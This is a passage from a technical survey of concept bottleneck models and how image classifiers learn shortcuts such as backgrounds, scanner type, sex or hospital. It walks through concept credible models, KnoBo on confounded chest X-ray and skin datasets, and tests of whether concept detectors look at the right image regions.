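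Corrections did not always fully repair a model, even when its accuracy stayed above the baseline. In the 22-concept version, with the pairing broken and all 22 concepts corrected, IntCEM was still more than 10 points less accurate than MixCEM. Both models received the same true values, so the difference must come from what else they passed to f and how f used it.

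## When the concepts themselves carry the shortcut

In TravelingBirds, the concept detectors learned from the same misleading photographs as the rest of the model. Detectors can also be trained on separate data. For example, a hospital could train a bone-spur detector on images from many scanners and reuse it for a task whose training images are biased. In *Learning Concept Credible Models for Mitigating Shortcuts*, Wang, Jabbour and colleagues (2022) worked out what is possible when the concepts don't carry the shortcut, then tested what happens when they do.

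### Known concepts, unknown concepts and a shortcut

Their setting has four variables. Y is the label, such as the severity of knee arthritis. S is the shortcut, such as the scanner type. If hospitals often use a mobile scanner for patients who have trouble walking, the scanner type predicts severe arthritis even though it has nothing to do with the knee. C stands for the known concepts, such as bone spurs, and U for equally important features that nobody has listed.

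In the causal graph, C and U make up the part of the image that is relevant to the label, Y, so changing them changes Y. S changes only the irrelevant part. S is correlated with C and U in the training data, but this correlation may not hold where people use the model.

Wang and colleagues include U because experts' lists are incomplete. Clinicians correctly identify the cause of acute respiratory failure only about 70% of the time. An earlier model for this task learned to use a "saber-sheath" trachea, a windpipe narrowed from the sides, as a sign that a patient's chronic lung disease had flared up. Most clinicians would have listed overinflated lungs but not the narrowed windpipe, so a CBM built from their list would have missed it. Wang and colleagues therefore aim for a model that uses C and U but not S, even though nobody has named U or S.

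### Two assumptions about the concepts

The first assumption is that changing S does not change C. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) calls this property counterfactual invariance, meaning that the output would be the same if S were different and everything else stayed the same.

Wang and colleagues illustrate the assumption by noting that a different scanner does not give a patient a bone spur. But C in their model is the output of a concept detector, and that output could change with the scanner even though the knee does not. The "webbed feet" detector in the worked example violates the assumption, because its output rises from 0.05 to 0.73 when water replaces land behind the same landbird.

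The second assumption is that S adds no information about Y once C is known (Y ⊥⊥ S | C). Among patients with the same radiological findings, those X-rayed on a mobile scanner should have the same distribution of severity as the others. If they don't, using the scanner type improves accuracy on the training data, so training will reward a model for using it.

Neither assumption can be tested without knowing S. The first could be tested directly by X-raying the same knee on two scanners and comparing the detector's outputs, but only someone who already suspected the scanner would think to do this. If the hospital had recorded the scanner type, an analyst could at least check whether the detector's outputs differ between scanners among patients with equally severe arthritis. *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (2023) describes this kind of conditional independence as one of the only testable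 implications of counterfactual invariance. Passing the check would not prove the assumption, and the right check depends on what causes what in the data. Testing the second assumption also requires a record of S, because it means comparing patients who have the same C but different S.

A model might ignore S because C and U predict the label better or are easier to learn. Wang (2022), in *Using Expert Interpretation and Reasoning to Guide Model Selection in Machine Learning*, points out that this can't be relied on, since checking it requires knowing all three variables in advance.

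### Why the training data cannot decide

A small linear example shows what goes wrong. Suppose Y = C + U, and a model receives C, S and U as inputs. In the training data C and S are always equal, while U varies separately. Then every prediction of the form

Ŷ = (1 − t)·C + t·S + U

fits the training data perfectly, whatever the number t. Because S equals C in training, the first two terms always add up to C. The number t measures how much the model relies on the shortcut, and the data contain no information about it.

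The training method therefore determines which solution the model learns. A common choice is the minimum-norm solution, which has the smallest sum of squared weights. Here that sum is (1 − t)² + t² + 1. Its derivative, −2(1 − t) + 2t, is zero at t = 0.5, so the model splits the weight evenly between the concept and the shortcut.

For a patient with C = 1, U = 1 and S = 0, a combination missing from the training data, the right answer is 2 but the model predicts 1.5. More training data of the same kind would not help, because C equals S in all of it. If a person corrected a wrong value of C, the prediction would move only half as far as it should.

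A CBM that uses only C has t = 0, so it avoids the shortcut, but it also ignores U and cannot fit the data. If U tends to rise with C, the CBM gives C too much weight, because that weight includes part of U's effect. More data does not shrink this bias.

### Two ways to bring in the unknown concepts

Wang and colleagues propose two versions of a solution they call a concept credible model. Both add a side channel to the bottleneck so that the model can learn U, and both are designed to keep S out of that channel.

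The residual version first trains a CBM, then trains a second model to predict the CBM's error. The final prediction is the sum of the two outputs. In the linear example, with U independent of C and S, the CBM learns C plus the average of U. The remaining error is U minus its average, which is independent of S, so the shortcut doesn't help the second model predict it.

This version fails when U is correlated with S. Suppose that U rises by an average of half a point for each point of C, and that all variables have mean zero. The CBM then learns 1.5·C, which leaves U − 0.5·C for the second model to fit. Since C and S are equal in training, the minimum-norm solution splits the −0.5 coefficient equally between them. The two models then sum to 1.25·C − 0.25·S + U. For the patient with C = 1, U = 1 and S = 0, the sum is 2.25. This is closer to 2 than the ordinary model's 1.5, but the prediction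 still depends on the scanner.

The other version trains on the concepts and the image together and penalises weights on anything that is not a known concept. Its prediction is θ_c·g(x) + θ_x·h(x), where g(x) holds the detected concepts, h(x) holds features from the last layer of an ordinary network, and θ_c and θ_x are their weights. Training minimises the label error plus λ times the penalty

J = ‖θ_x‖₁ + √( ‖θ_x‖₁² + ‖θ_c‖₂² )

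where ‖θ_x‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights on the image features and ‖θ_c‖₂² is the sum of the squared weights on the concepts. The penalty is called EYE, for "expert yielded estimates", and comes from Wang, Oh and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Credible Models*, who designed it for linear models of patient risk.

In the linear example, S and U count as image features, so for t between 0 and 1 the penalty is 1 + t + √((1 + t)² + (1 − t)²). This is 2.41 at t = 0, 3.08 at t = 0.5 and 4 at t = 1. All these solutions fit the data equally well, so minimising the penalty gives t = 0. The common lasso penalty, which sums the absolute weights, would be 2 for every t in this range and so would not favour the concept over the shortcut.

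A simpler penalty that squares the concept weights and takes absolute values of the rest would not be reliable. Squares grow quickly, so once the total weight is large enough, putting the excess on the shortcut gives a smaller penalty. The square root in EYE removes this dependence on scale.

EYE can handle a U that is correlated with S, as long as S adds nothing beyond C. If S does add something, giving it up increases the label error. The rule for choosing λ then also favors a weaker penalty. Wang and colleagues pick the largest λ for which accuracy on biased validation images is not significantly below that of an ordinary network. If the ordinary network gets part of its accuracy from the shortcut, the EYE model has to match that part too.

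The proofs that both versions recover the right weights cover linear models in which C and S are perfectly correlated, so the case for using the method on image networks depends on experiments. With a weaker correlation, an ordinary regression on C, S and U would also find the right weights given enough data.

### Image noise as a shortcut

In the first experiment, Wang and colleagues added random noise to the photographs in CUB, because species that are harder to photograph in the wild might have grainier pictures. They used ten noise levels, starting at zero, and assigned 20 of the 200 species to each.

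They built the data so that both assumptions held. They trained the concept detectors on images whose noise was unrelated to the species, so using the noise would not have helped the detectors. For the biased images, they set the noise level according to the species that a separate CBM, trained on clean images, predicted from the concepts. The noise therefore could not add any information about the species beyond what the concepts provided.

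| Model | Accuracy, biased images | Accuracy, clean images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 75.7% | 55.8% |
| CBM | 71.6% | 72.8% |
| Concepts plus image, no penalty | 76.0% | 69.7% |
| Residual version | 75.6% | 76.0% |
| EYE version | 76.0% | 75.2% |

The clean images have no noise, but in training only a tenth of the species typically appeared without it. The shortcut therefore points to the wrong species for most of the test birds, and the ordinary network's accuracy fell by 20 points. The CBM's accuracy did not fall, but on biased images it was about four points less accurate than the others because it could not use U.

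A network given both the concepts and the image recovered those four points but partly relied on the shortcut again, and its accuracy fell by six points on clean images. This network is the EYE model without its penalty (λ = 0), so the penalty accounts for the difference between 69.7% and 75.2%. The two credible models did about equally well, given confidence intervals of about ±1 point.

Heat maps of the pixels that influenced each prediction would not have revealed the problem. They highlighted the bird in every model, including the ordinary network, because noise has no particular location in an image.

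### Detectors trained on biased photographs

The CBM's accuracy stayed stable here, but on TravelingBirds, CBMs made far more errors than on ordinary CUB. Noise and backgrounds are different shortcuts, so this comparison alone does not prove that the detectors' training made the difference. Wang and colleagues tested the effect of that training more directly by training the detectors on biased images as well. They varied T, the probability that an image's noise level was set by its species rather than at random.

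Both credible models were more accurate on clean images than the alternatives until T reached 1, where every image followed the pattern and their advantage disappeared. Even a modest share of exceptions seems to have been enough for the detectors to learn something other than noise. TravelingBirds corresponds to T = 1, since none of its training images break the pairing of species and scene.

The linear example shows why the method fails in the extreme case, where C always equals S in the training data. A detector trained to predict C from these data has the same ambiguity as the label model, and its minimum-norm solution is 0.5·C + 0.5·S. The EYE penalty pushes the model to rely on this detector and ignore S everywhere else, so the model predicts 0.5·C + 0.5·S + U, the same as the ordinary model. The penalty removes the shortcut from the side channel, but S still affects the prediction through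 the concept detector.

A bottleneck thus protects against a shortcut only to the extent that its concepts were learned without that shortcut. Human correction can still fix the predictions in this example, however. If a person replaces the detector's output with the true C, this last model predicts C + U, which is right for every patient.

Wang and colleagues also broke the second assumption by replacing some of the concepts with random numbers. With 100 concepts replaced, knowing the noise level improved a linear prediction considerably. The CBM did much worse because it had only the concepts to use. The credible models outperformed the ordinary network on clean images until no real concepts were left, at which point they performed like it. In a harsher variant, the noise depended on the true species, so it carried information found in neither C nor U. The EYE version still beat the ordinary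 network on clean images, but the residual version sometimes did worse.

### Sex as a shortcut in chest X-rays

The second main experiment used MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of chest X-rays with radiology reports. The label was pulmonary edema, excess fluid in the lungs. Wang and colleagues raised the correlation between being male and having edema to 0.65 in the training data by dropping some of the women with edema and some of the men without it.

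The concepts C were the 2,048 numbers in the last layer of a network trained on a related task, recognising an enlarged heart, which can accompany the heart failure that causes edema. These numbers could still encode sex, the shortcut, even though sex and an enlarged heart had a correlation of only −0.025 in the original data. Wang presents this experiment as the case in which both assumptions fail.

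These numbers also have no names, so a radiologist could not inspect or correct them like the concepts in a typical CBM. The experiment is evidence about reusing features from another task, and only indirectly about bone spurs or other findings that a person can check.

The correlation between sex and edema ranged from −1 to 1 across the test sets. Every model became much less accurate as the correlation reversed, which Wang and colleagues call inevitable because sex helps predict edema even when C is known. The EYE version did best overall. It beat the CBM by the most when the test data resembled the training data, and the other models by the most when the correlation reversed.

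When the correlations in the training data were stronger, the CBM overtook the EYE version on test data that were very different from the training data. One would expect this if the side channel had learned some of the shortcut despite the penalty. A hospital that expected a large shift might therefore prefer the plain CBM, even though it is less accurate on patients like those in the training data.

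A third test predicted death in hospital from intensive-care records. Wang and colleagues treated features correlated with the doctors' known risk factors as shortcuts and set them to zero at test time. The EYE version did best when these correlations were high and came second to the CBM when they were lower. The residual version had difficulty outperforming the simpler models because the remaining features were correlated with the shortcuts, the weakness the linear example predicts.

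### Cleaning the concepts and checking the rest

*Debiasing Concept-based Explanations with Causal Analysis* (Bahadori and Heckerman, 2020) presents an earlier method for repairing contaminated concepts instead of assuming clean ones. Bahadori and Heckerman suppose that a hidden influence affects both the image and the recorded concept values. They replace each concept value with its average over all examples with the same label, and train the detector to predict these averages. If the influence is unrelated to the label, it shifts every average by the same amount, so it doesn't change the differences between them.

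A shortcut is by definition related to the label, so the averaging leaves most of it in place. Suppose annotators who cannot see a bird's feet tend to mark them as webbed when the bird is over water. In the worked example, water appears behind 88% of the waterbirds and 12% of the landbirds. The average for waterbirds contains 88% of the annotators' error and the average for landbirds contains 12%, so the classes still differ by 76% of the error. The method suits influences, such as glare, that affect both classes equally.

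Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025) study reasoning shortcuts, in which a model predicts labels accurately from poor concepts even when given the correct label predictor. For instance, suppose the label is "yes" when exactly one of two concepts is present. A detector that reports each concept as present when it is absent, and absent when it is present, still produces the right label every time. If a person then corrects one of the two concepts, the label becomes wrong. Bortolotti and colleagues derive conditions under which training identifies the right concepts and label predictor, and find that existing methods often fail to meet them in practice.

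The unknown concepts need checking too. Wang and colleagues did not examine what their side channels had learned, and they recommend that experts do so because EYE cannot exclude a shortcut that adds information beyond C. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) describes a network that learned its own concepts from a dashboard-camera dataset, picking up mostly background and ignoring red lights. Researchers still build models that combine incomplete concept lists with a residual, such as *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), so what the residual contains still matters in practice.

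## Medical images confounded by sex, age and hospital

In *A Textbook Remedy for Domain Shifts*, Yang, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) trained concept detectors for medical images on separate data. They tested their CBM, KnoBo (short for "knowledge-enhanced bottlenecks"), on five chest X-ray datasets and five skin lesion datasets, each with a planted shortcut such as the patient's sex or age.

### Ten datasets whose groups switch places

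Each dataset has two classes and two groups of patients. In the training images, one class comes entirely from one group and the other class entirely from the other group. The test images reverse this pairing.

In ISIC-hospital, the classes are benign and malignant skin lesions, and the confounding factor is the hospital, in Barcelona or Vienna. If all the malignant lesions in training come from Vienna, all the malignant ones in the test set come from Barcelona. In NIH-age, the classes are chest X-rays with and without signs of disease, and the confounding factor is age, 30 or under versus 60 or over.

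The other X-ray datasets use sex, race, position (standing or lying down) and the public collection the image came from (NIH-CXR or CheXpert). The other skin datasets use sex, age, body site and skin colour.

As in TravelingBirds, no training image breaks the pattern. The test is harsher because it reverses the pairing, whereas TravelingBirds only shuffles it. A model that recognised only the group would score 100% on images with the training pairing and 0% on the test set. Guessing would score 50%, because both classes are equally common.

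Ordinary networks came close to that worst case. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a vision transformer, a common type of image network, on the dataset that confounds the disease with the collection. It scored 99.9% on images with the training pairing and 0.1% when the pairing was reversed. Its score fell by an average of 79.7 percentage points on the X-ray datasets and 48.0 on the skin datasets, or 64 overall, which matches their summary that models fell by "over 63%".

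### From medical articles to concept weights

KnoBo takes its concepts from medical documents. A search program first uses the class names to retrieve passages from 5.5 million PubMed articles. The language model GPT-4 turns the passages into yes-no questions about the image, such as "Is there ground-glass opacity?" (a hazy area in the lung). The search program then uses each new question to find more passages. Yang and colleagues kept the 150 concepts that their detectors recognised most accurately.

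The concept detectors are trained on a separate corpus, which for X-rays is MIMIC-CXR. For each concept, a language model labels 2,000 MIMIC-CXR radiology reports by whether they imply that the concept is present. A logistic regression is then trained to predict these labels from image features. Skin lesions had no comparable reports, so another model wrote captions for 56,590 images, and the quality of these machine-made labels limits the accuracy of the skin detectors.

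Finally, a linear label predictor f learns from the confounded images. A language model has stated in advance, for every class and concept, whether the concept should count for the class (+1) or against it (−1). A penalty pulls each weight towards its expected sign:

L_prior = (1 / (N·N_C)) · Σ | tanh(w_yc) − s_yc |

Here N is the number of classes, N_C the number of concepts, w_yc the weight of concept c for class y, and s_yc the expected sign of that weight. The sum runs over all classes and concepts, and tanh maps each weight to a value between −1 and 1. Training minimises the usual label error plus L_prior.

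If the expected sign is +1, a weight of 2 adds 0.04 to the sum, a weight of 0 adds 1, and a weight of −2 adds 1.96. The penalty therefore discourages weights near 0, and the language model cannot mark a concept as irrelevant. With two classes and 150 concepts, reversing the sign of one weight changes L_prior by less than 0.007, so a concept that fits the shortcut well can keep the wrong sign if this lowers the label error by more.

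### Which fault each step addresses

Because the concept detector g is trained on a separate corpus, MIMIC-CXR, it cannot learn a shortcut from the pairing of age and disease in NIH-age.

The sign penalty addresses a shortcut in f. Suppose one concept is "Are the arteries calcified?", which is more often true of older patients. Based on the medical literature, its expected sign for disease is positive. If the sick patients in training are young, a negative weight on this concept lowers the label error, and the penalty counteracts it. But if they are old, the shortcut also produces a positive weight, so the penalty reinforces it.

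KnoBo has no side channel. Its concept list also gives some protection, because GPT-4 was instructed to list visible findings that help with diagnosis, which should exclude a concept like "the patient is male".

### How much accuracy survived the reversal

| Model | X-rays, training pairing | X-rays, reversed | Skin, training pairing | Skin, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned vision transformer | 96.7% | 17.0% | 95.6% | 47.6% |
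| Linear layer on frozen image features | 95.2% | 30.7% | 91.9% | 52.1% |
| Concepts plus a side channel | 95.2% | 30.6% | 92.2% | 52.0% |
| KnoBo without the sign penalty | 91.6% | 48.1% | 86.5% | 69.1% |
| KnoBo with ready-made concept scores | 87.8% | 51.5% | 83.7% | 69.4% |
| KnoBo | 89.7% | 58.8% | 86.0% | 70.5% |

With the pairing reversed, KnoBo beat the fine-tuned transformer by 41.8 points on X-rays and 22.9 on skin lesions. Part of this gain does not come from concepts. Freezing the image network and training only a linear layer on top recovered 13.7 and 4.5 points, probably because a model with fewer adjustable parameters is less able to fit the shortcut.

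The third row is the hybrid version of the post-hoc CBM, which adds a side channel to KnoBo's list of concepts. It did no better than the linear layer without concepts, which is what one would expect if the side channel let the model use the shortcut. However, this model also lacks KnoBo's detectors and sign penalty, so the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of the side channel.

The sign penalty raised accuracy by 10.7 points on X-rays with the training pairing reversed and lowered it by 1.9 points on images that kept the training pairing. On skin lesions it raised accuracy by only 1.4 points, which could be due to chance because the test sets had 260 to 600 images.

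Yang and colleagues also trained an image network on the same concept labels but without a bottleneck. It reached 55.1% on reversed X-rays, close to KnoBo's 58.8%, but only 59.1% on reversed skin images. On X-rays, much of the benefit seems to come from the concept labels rather than from forcing the prediction through named concepts.

On ten datasets without a planted shortcut, KnoBo averaged 73.1% on X-rays, compared with 73.8% for the linear layer. On skin lesions it scored 78.1%, about six points below the fine-tuned transformer.

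### Where the gap stayed large

An average accuracy of 58.8% is only nine points better than guessing, and the individual results vary widely. When the shortcut was race, KnoBo's accuracy on X-rays fell only from 84.0% to 79.0%, and when it was sex, from 88.6% to 78.6%. On ISIC-hospital, KnoBo's accuracy fell from 88.2% to 77.5%, while the transformer's fell from 99.2% to 10.0%.

KnoBo did much worse on the other three X-ray datasets. Its accuracy fell from 88.8% to 38.8% when the shortcut was age, from 95.7% to 45.3% when it was position, and from 91.6% to 52.3% when it was the collection. For age and position it did worse than guessing, so it must still have relied on the group.

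One likely reason is that the separate corpus contains some of the same shortcuts. Hospitals X-ray patients lying down when they are too ill to stand, so position probably correlates with many findings in MIMIC-CXR too. A detector could learn to use position there, which would violate Wang and colleagues' assumption that the shortcut does not change the detected concepts.

Age could cause errors even with perfect detectors, as in the example of the calcified arteries, and truthful corrections would not repair those.

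People had little direct involvement, and nobody corrected concept values for individual patients. Documents and language models determined the concepts and the expected signs, although doctors could set the signs instead. Two medical students later rated a sample of the PubMed concepts on a scale from 1 to 4. Their average scores for relevance to diagnosis were 3.70 for X-rays and 3.83 for skin images, but their scores for how well one could verify the concept from the image were lower, at 2.77 and 3.20.

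### Steering a network towards concept directions

*In-hoc Concept Representations to Regularise Deep Learning in Medical Imaging* (Corbetta, Six Dijkstra et al., 2025) uses concepts to train an ordinary network rather than a CBM. Its method, LCRReg, penalises internal activity that does not point in the direction of a medical concept.

To find such a direction, they need pairs of images that differ only in the concept. They make these by cutting lesions, including microaneurysms (tiny bulges in the blood vessels), out of annotated retina photographs and pasting them onto healthy retinas. For comparison, they paste patches of healthy tissue in the same way. A linear classifier then learns to separate the network's activations for the two sets, and the vector perpendicular to its boundary is the concept direction. The main training images need no concept labels.

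In the main version, the penalty for one layer is

1 − ⟨a, â⟩ / (‖a‖·‖â‖)

where a is the layer's activation vector for an image and â is its projection onto the space that the concept directions span. This is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the two. Suppose a is (3, 4), with the first number measuring a lesion and the second a shortcut. Then â is (3, 0), the cosine is 0.6, and the penalty is 0.4. If the network stops encoding the shortcut, the penalty drops to zero.

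Corbetta and colleagues added visual markers to retina photographs so that the marker always matched the label, healthy or diseased, then swapped the markers at test time. LCRReg raised balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes, from 43.7% to 65.7% for the network DenseNet121 and from 18.0% to 49.1% for InceptionV3, but only from 14.6% to 16.8% for ResNet152, the largest network. None of these differences was individually statistically significant. On photographs without markers, InceptionV3 lost 13 points with LCRReg.

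Gains on natural shifts were smaller. Across five retina datasets from other sources, LCRReg raised the average from 57.2% to 58.3%.

The strength of the penalty is hard to choose. When the validation images contained the same markers as the training images, automatic tuning favoured settings that let the model rely on the markers, and LCRReg made little difference. Corbetta and colleagues instead reused settings from a toy experiment with simple shapes. KnoBo's penalty has a fixed strength, but Yang and colleagues also used confounded validation images to choose which version of each model to test.

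### Medical shortcuts in 2026

Newer models still use medical shortcuts. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) describes a large multimodal model that classified chest X-rays as normal or abnormal. One of its most influential concepts was "wiring", meaning pacemaker wires and heart-monitor leads, which show that a doctor already suspected illness.

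In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) penalise a model during training for relying on features that an automated procedure has identified as spurious. On a confounded version of CheXpert, the model's worst-group accuracy reached the ceiling. The result is much stronger than KnoBo's on X-rays, but the two experiments used different shortcuts and measures.

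Clinicians can also direct the retraining. In *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026), a coding agent flagged that a detector of collapsed lungs might depend on chest drains and proposed training a separate drain detector. A clinician approved the plan, and the agent used the drain detector's predictions to rebalance the training data, among other changes. The share of false positives attributable to drains fell from 40% to 19%. As in KnoBo, medical knowledge changed how the model treats every image.

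### Tests of clinicians' corrections

No published experiment appears to have had clinicians correct concepts on medical images with a known confound. Such an experiment on KnoBo's datasets would need new labels, because the existing ones give the disease and the group but not the answers to 150 questions about each image.

Several medical papers simulate a clinician's corrections with stored labels on ordinary test data. *NeRD* (2026) reports that "clinician intervention" raised accuracy on skin lesions from 80.8% to 85.8%. The simulated clinician intervened only where the diagnosis was already wrong, so the corrections could not lower accuracy. A real clinician would not know in advance which diagnoses were wrong. *Less Annotation, More Interpretation* (2026) replaces only the concept predictions that are wrong, calls this an oracle analysis, and leaves tests with radiologists to future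 work.

He, Tang and colleagues (2025) state in *Training-free Test-time Improvement for Explainable Medical Image Classification* that concept corrections do not consistently help on medical images from new sources. Their method adjusts concepts for a whole source at once, setting unreliable ones to zero and doubling those that respond too weakly. With four labelled images per class, this raised one model's accuracy on a new skin dataset from 65.7% to 70.3%.

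In *Beyond Explanation*, a study of ovarian ultrasound by Thapa, Quest and colleagues (2026), an algorithm searched for the smallest set of concept changes that would turn a wrong prediction into the right one. These edits are counterfactual because the algorithm picks concept values for their effect on the label. Experts reviewed the predictions and changes on images from a different distribution. Fine-tuning f on the edited concepts raised accuracy on such images from 74.0% to 75.3%.

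The most careful expert labels come from *When Lower Harm Misleads* (Lai, Yue and colleagues, 2026). Two experienced readers described breast ultrasound images without knowing the diagnosis or the model's predictions, and a senior reader settled their disagreements. Lai and colleagues used these labels as corrections and found that, in all 21 comparisons, training a model against its worst-case corrections reduced the benefit of corrections more than it reduced the harm.

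Their images come from three sources, but they did not pair a source with a diagnosis. They plan to release the labels for two public collections. Someone could then build that test by taking benign training images from one collection and malignant ones from the other, as Yang and colleagues did with hospitals.

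## Concept detectors that are accurate for the wrong reason

Yang and colleagues could expose the shortcuts in their medical models because they had planted the shortcuts and could reverse them. Usually nobody knows which shortcut to reverse, and a detector that relies on one can still be highly accurate on images from the same source, as with the "webbed feet" detector in the worked example. If 97% of the photographs in a collection show a bird with either both a white breast and a white tail or neither, a "white tail" detector that uses only the breast can be 97% accurate, the same as Koh and colleagues' detectors on CUB.

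Several tests can reveal such a detector without anyone naming the shortcut first.

### Covering part of the image

*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2024) tests whether concept detectors use only the relevant part of an image, a property called locality. Each concept has a local region, the smallest set of pixels that fully determines its value. For "white tail", this region is the tail, so changing other pixels should not affect the detector's output.

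Their three measures all average a change |gⱼ(x′) − gⱼ(x)| over the concepts, where gⱼ(x) is the output for concept j on image x. They differ in how they choose the second image, x′. "Locality leakage" uses the x′ that changes the output most, among those an algorithm can find without altering the concept's local region. Despite its name, it does not measure leakage of label information. "Locality intervention" chooses x′ from the other images in the dataset with the same true value for the concept, taking the one whose output differs most. "Locality masking" blacks out one region of x, either the concept's own or an unrelated concept's.

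For example, suppose a detector returns 0.90 for "white tail". Blacking out the tail lowers the score to 0.80, and blacking out the breast lowers it to 0.81. The breast affects the score almost as much as the tail does, even though it is irrelevant to the concept.

| Images | Model | Change, own region masked | Change, unrelated region masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple shapes | CBM | 0.500 | 0.052 |
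| CUB | CBM | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| CUB | Concept embedding model | 0.035 | 0.034 |
| COCO | CBM | 0.144 | 0.095 |

On CUB, masking an unrelated body part changed a concept detector's output 95% as much as masking the part the concept describes. The detectors did somewhat better on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes in which the concepts are separate objects such as bowls and spoons.

Masking the tail usually left the predicted tail colour unchanged, and Raman and colleagues conclude that the detectors infer it from the body or head. But the test shows only that the detectors can usually predict the colour without seeing the tail. A detector that used both the tail and the breast, but needed only one of them, would give the same result.

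They also suggest that concept embedding models may help with locality, because these models did better on some measures, but the CUB figures don't support this. The embedding model's output hardly changed when any region was masked, including the concept's own, which is a sign that the model is insensitive to masking, not that it relies on the right region.

The first row of the table comes from artificial images in which each position holds a triangle or a square. The shapes are independent, so the training data contain no shortcut. Detectors of three to seven layers all reached perfect concept accuracy, yet the most damaging changes outside the local region moved their outputs by at least 0.4 on average, and by more than 0.9 for the deepest detectors. Early stopping, penalizing large weights and training on altered images each either failed to solve the problem or reduced accuracy.

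This does not mean that those detectors normally used the wrong shape. When Raman and colleagues masked the right shape, the seven-layer detector's output changed by 0.500, about what guessing would produce. When they masked another shape, it changed by only 0.052. The algorithm's changes had a large effect because carefully computed noise can override a detector, as it can other neural networks. The masking result on CUB is better evidence of detectors relying on the wrong parts of an image in ordinary use.

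More varied training data helped. Locality intervention fell to 0.06 on the shapes and 0.14 on CUB and COCO when the training set included half of the available concept combinations instead of a quarter. But this measure compares two whole images, so part of the difference may come from the local region itself, for instance if one bird's tail is in shadow.

### Tests without black patches

A photograph with a black patch is unlike anything in the training data, so a model's output may change because the image looks strange. *CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) avoids measures that rely on such patches for this reason. Raman and colleagues found the same pattern with patches of average colour, so the black colour is unlikely to be the cause, but those patches also look unnatural.

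One alternative in *CBM-Bench* uses synthetic bird pictures in which one attribute replaces another. The detector should register the new attribute and stop registering the old one. Another alternative computes a heat map of the pixels that raised a concept's score and measures

(sum of the map inside the annotated region) / (sum of the map over the whole image)

If the heat map for "white tail" sums to 10 and the tail accounts for 3 of that, the score is 0.3. Alshami and colleagues found that detectors located concepts poorly even in models with high concept and task accuracy. Heat maps are only approximate, but they don't have the masking test's weakness, so the agreement between the two methods matters.

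Saralajew and colleagues computed each concept score from a single square of the image, at most 33 pixels wide, so they knew exactly where each score came from without using heat maps. A separate classifier recovered the species from these scores 43% of the time, compared with 72% from an ordinary network's scores. Much of the information about species in ordinary concept scores therefore comes from a wider area than one small patch.

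Even with the restriction, the detectors often used the head to predict concepts about the body, wings and tail. A head can be enough to identify a species, and with class-level labels the species determines every concept.

Training on annotated regions addresses the problem more directly, but someone has to mark the regions. *What Truly Grounds a Concept?* (2026) describes a model that learns from marked regions as well as concept labels. On each of six datasets, its location score was 8.6 to 42.2 points higher than the best competing model's. For regions that cover less than 1% of the image, such as eyes and beaks, it found the right place 83.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% to 52.1% for three other models. The score fell sharply when the same architecture was trained without region labels.

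### Concepts that occur together

Correlated concepts are one reason a detector might use the wrong body part. In *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models*, Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher (2023) edited the bill out of a CUB photograph, and a detector still confidently predicted the bill's colour, length and shape. It still made two of those three predictions when they removed the whole head.

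Because one photograph is weak evidence, they also devised a test that doesn't require editing images. For any two concepts, they split the test images into those that have both or neither and those that have exactly one. In the white tail example, the detector that uses only the breast would be right on every image in the first set and wrong on every image in the second. On CUB, real detectors were less accurate on images with exactly one of two strongly correlated concepts. The gap was largest for correlations near 1 or −1.

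This test and image editing can give different results. On German traffic signs, the concepts "number 1" and "number 2" have a correlation of 0.64. The test suggested that the detector for "2" was at fault, because it was less accurate on signs with exactly one of the two numbers. But when Heidemann and colleagues erased the 1 from a sign, neither detector's output changed much, while erasing the 2 changed both. They suspect that other correlated features were involved, which a comparison of two concepts cannot capture.

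To control the correlations, the researchers generated scenes with two to four shapes and trained detectors to report which of six shapes were present. In one training set, a torus (a ring) and an icosphere (a faceted ball) always appeared together or not at all. On test scenes without this correlation, accuracy was 99.5% for the torus but 43.1% for the icosphere, which is worse than random guessing. The detectors had learned to recognize the torus, the easier shape, and used it for both concepts. When cubes and spheres always appeared together, the detectors learned neither properly, with accuracies of 66.1% and 78.4%.

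The correlation also lowered accuracy on concepts outside the correlated pair. When the cube always appeared with the torus, accuracy on the cube fell to 44.0%, and accuracy on the cylinder fell to 77.2% even though nothing in the data linked it to either shape. This is likely because cubes and cylinders share visual features that the network no longer learned. Training a separate network for each concept raised accuracy on the cylinder to about 98%, but did not generally restore accuracy on the correlated concepts.

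With the full training set, the icosphere detector had trouble only when the correlation reached about 0.9. With less data, it had trouble at lower correlations. This fits Wang and colleagues' experiment with image noise, in which a modest share of exceptions let the detectors learn something other than the shortcut. Heidemann and colleagues also tried giving the exceptions, scenes with exactly one of the two shapes, 14 times the usual weight in training. At a correlation of 0.94, this raised the icosphere detector's accuracy from 71.9% to 80.6%. Reweighting can't help at a correlation of 1, because there are no such scenes.

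### Removing the background

In *Concept Labels Are Not Enough*, Huang, Lai and Yue (2026) masked everything except the main subject of each image. On CUB, a standard CBM's concept accuracy fell from 90.8% to 85.3%, while its task accuracy fell from 65.3% to 36.0%. On photographs of animals, concept accuracy fell by 3 points and task accuracy by 30.

The drop in concept accuracy means that about 16 of the 112 concept values for each bird are wrong instead of 10, and f has to choose among 200 species that may differ in only a few concepts. Task accuracy could also have fallen because f used small differences in the concept scores that carry information about the background. The experiment does not separate these explanations.

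It also can't show how much the detectors had relied on the background, because the masked photographs were unlike the training photographs in general. Swapping each background for one from another photograph of the same species would be a useful comparison, since the images would still look natural and would keep any correlation between species and background.

Huang and colleagues also trained a CBM with a penalty meant to group each concept's internal features separately. Before masking, its concept accuracy was about the same as the standard CBM's. Masking reduced its task accuracy from 68.7% to 40.2%, a slightly smaller drop than the standard CBM's. They trained each model only once and claim an association, not a causal link, between grouped features and robustness.

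### Correcting a detector that uses the wrong part

None of these location tests measured what happens when a person corrects the affected concepts. Huang and colleagues found that replacing predicted concepts with true ones raised task accuracy, but they used ordinary images, not the masked ones. The consequences for corrections therefore have to be inferred from how CBMs work.

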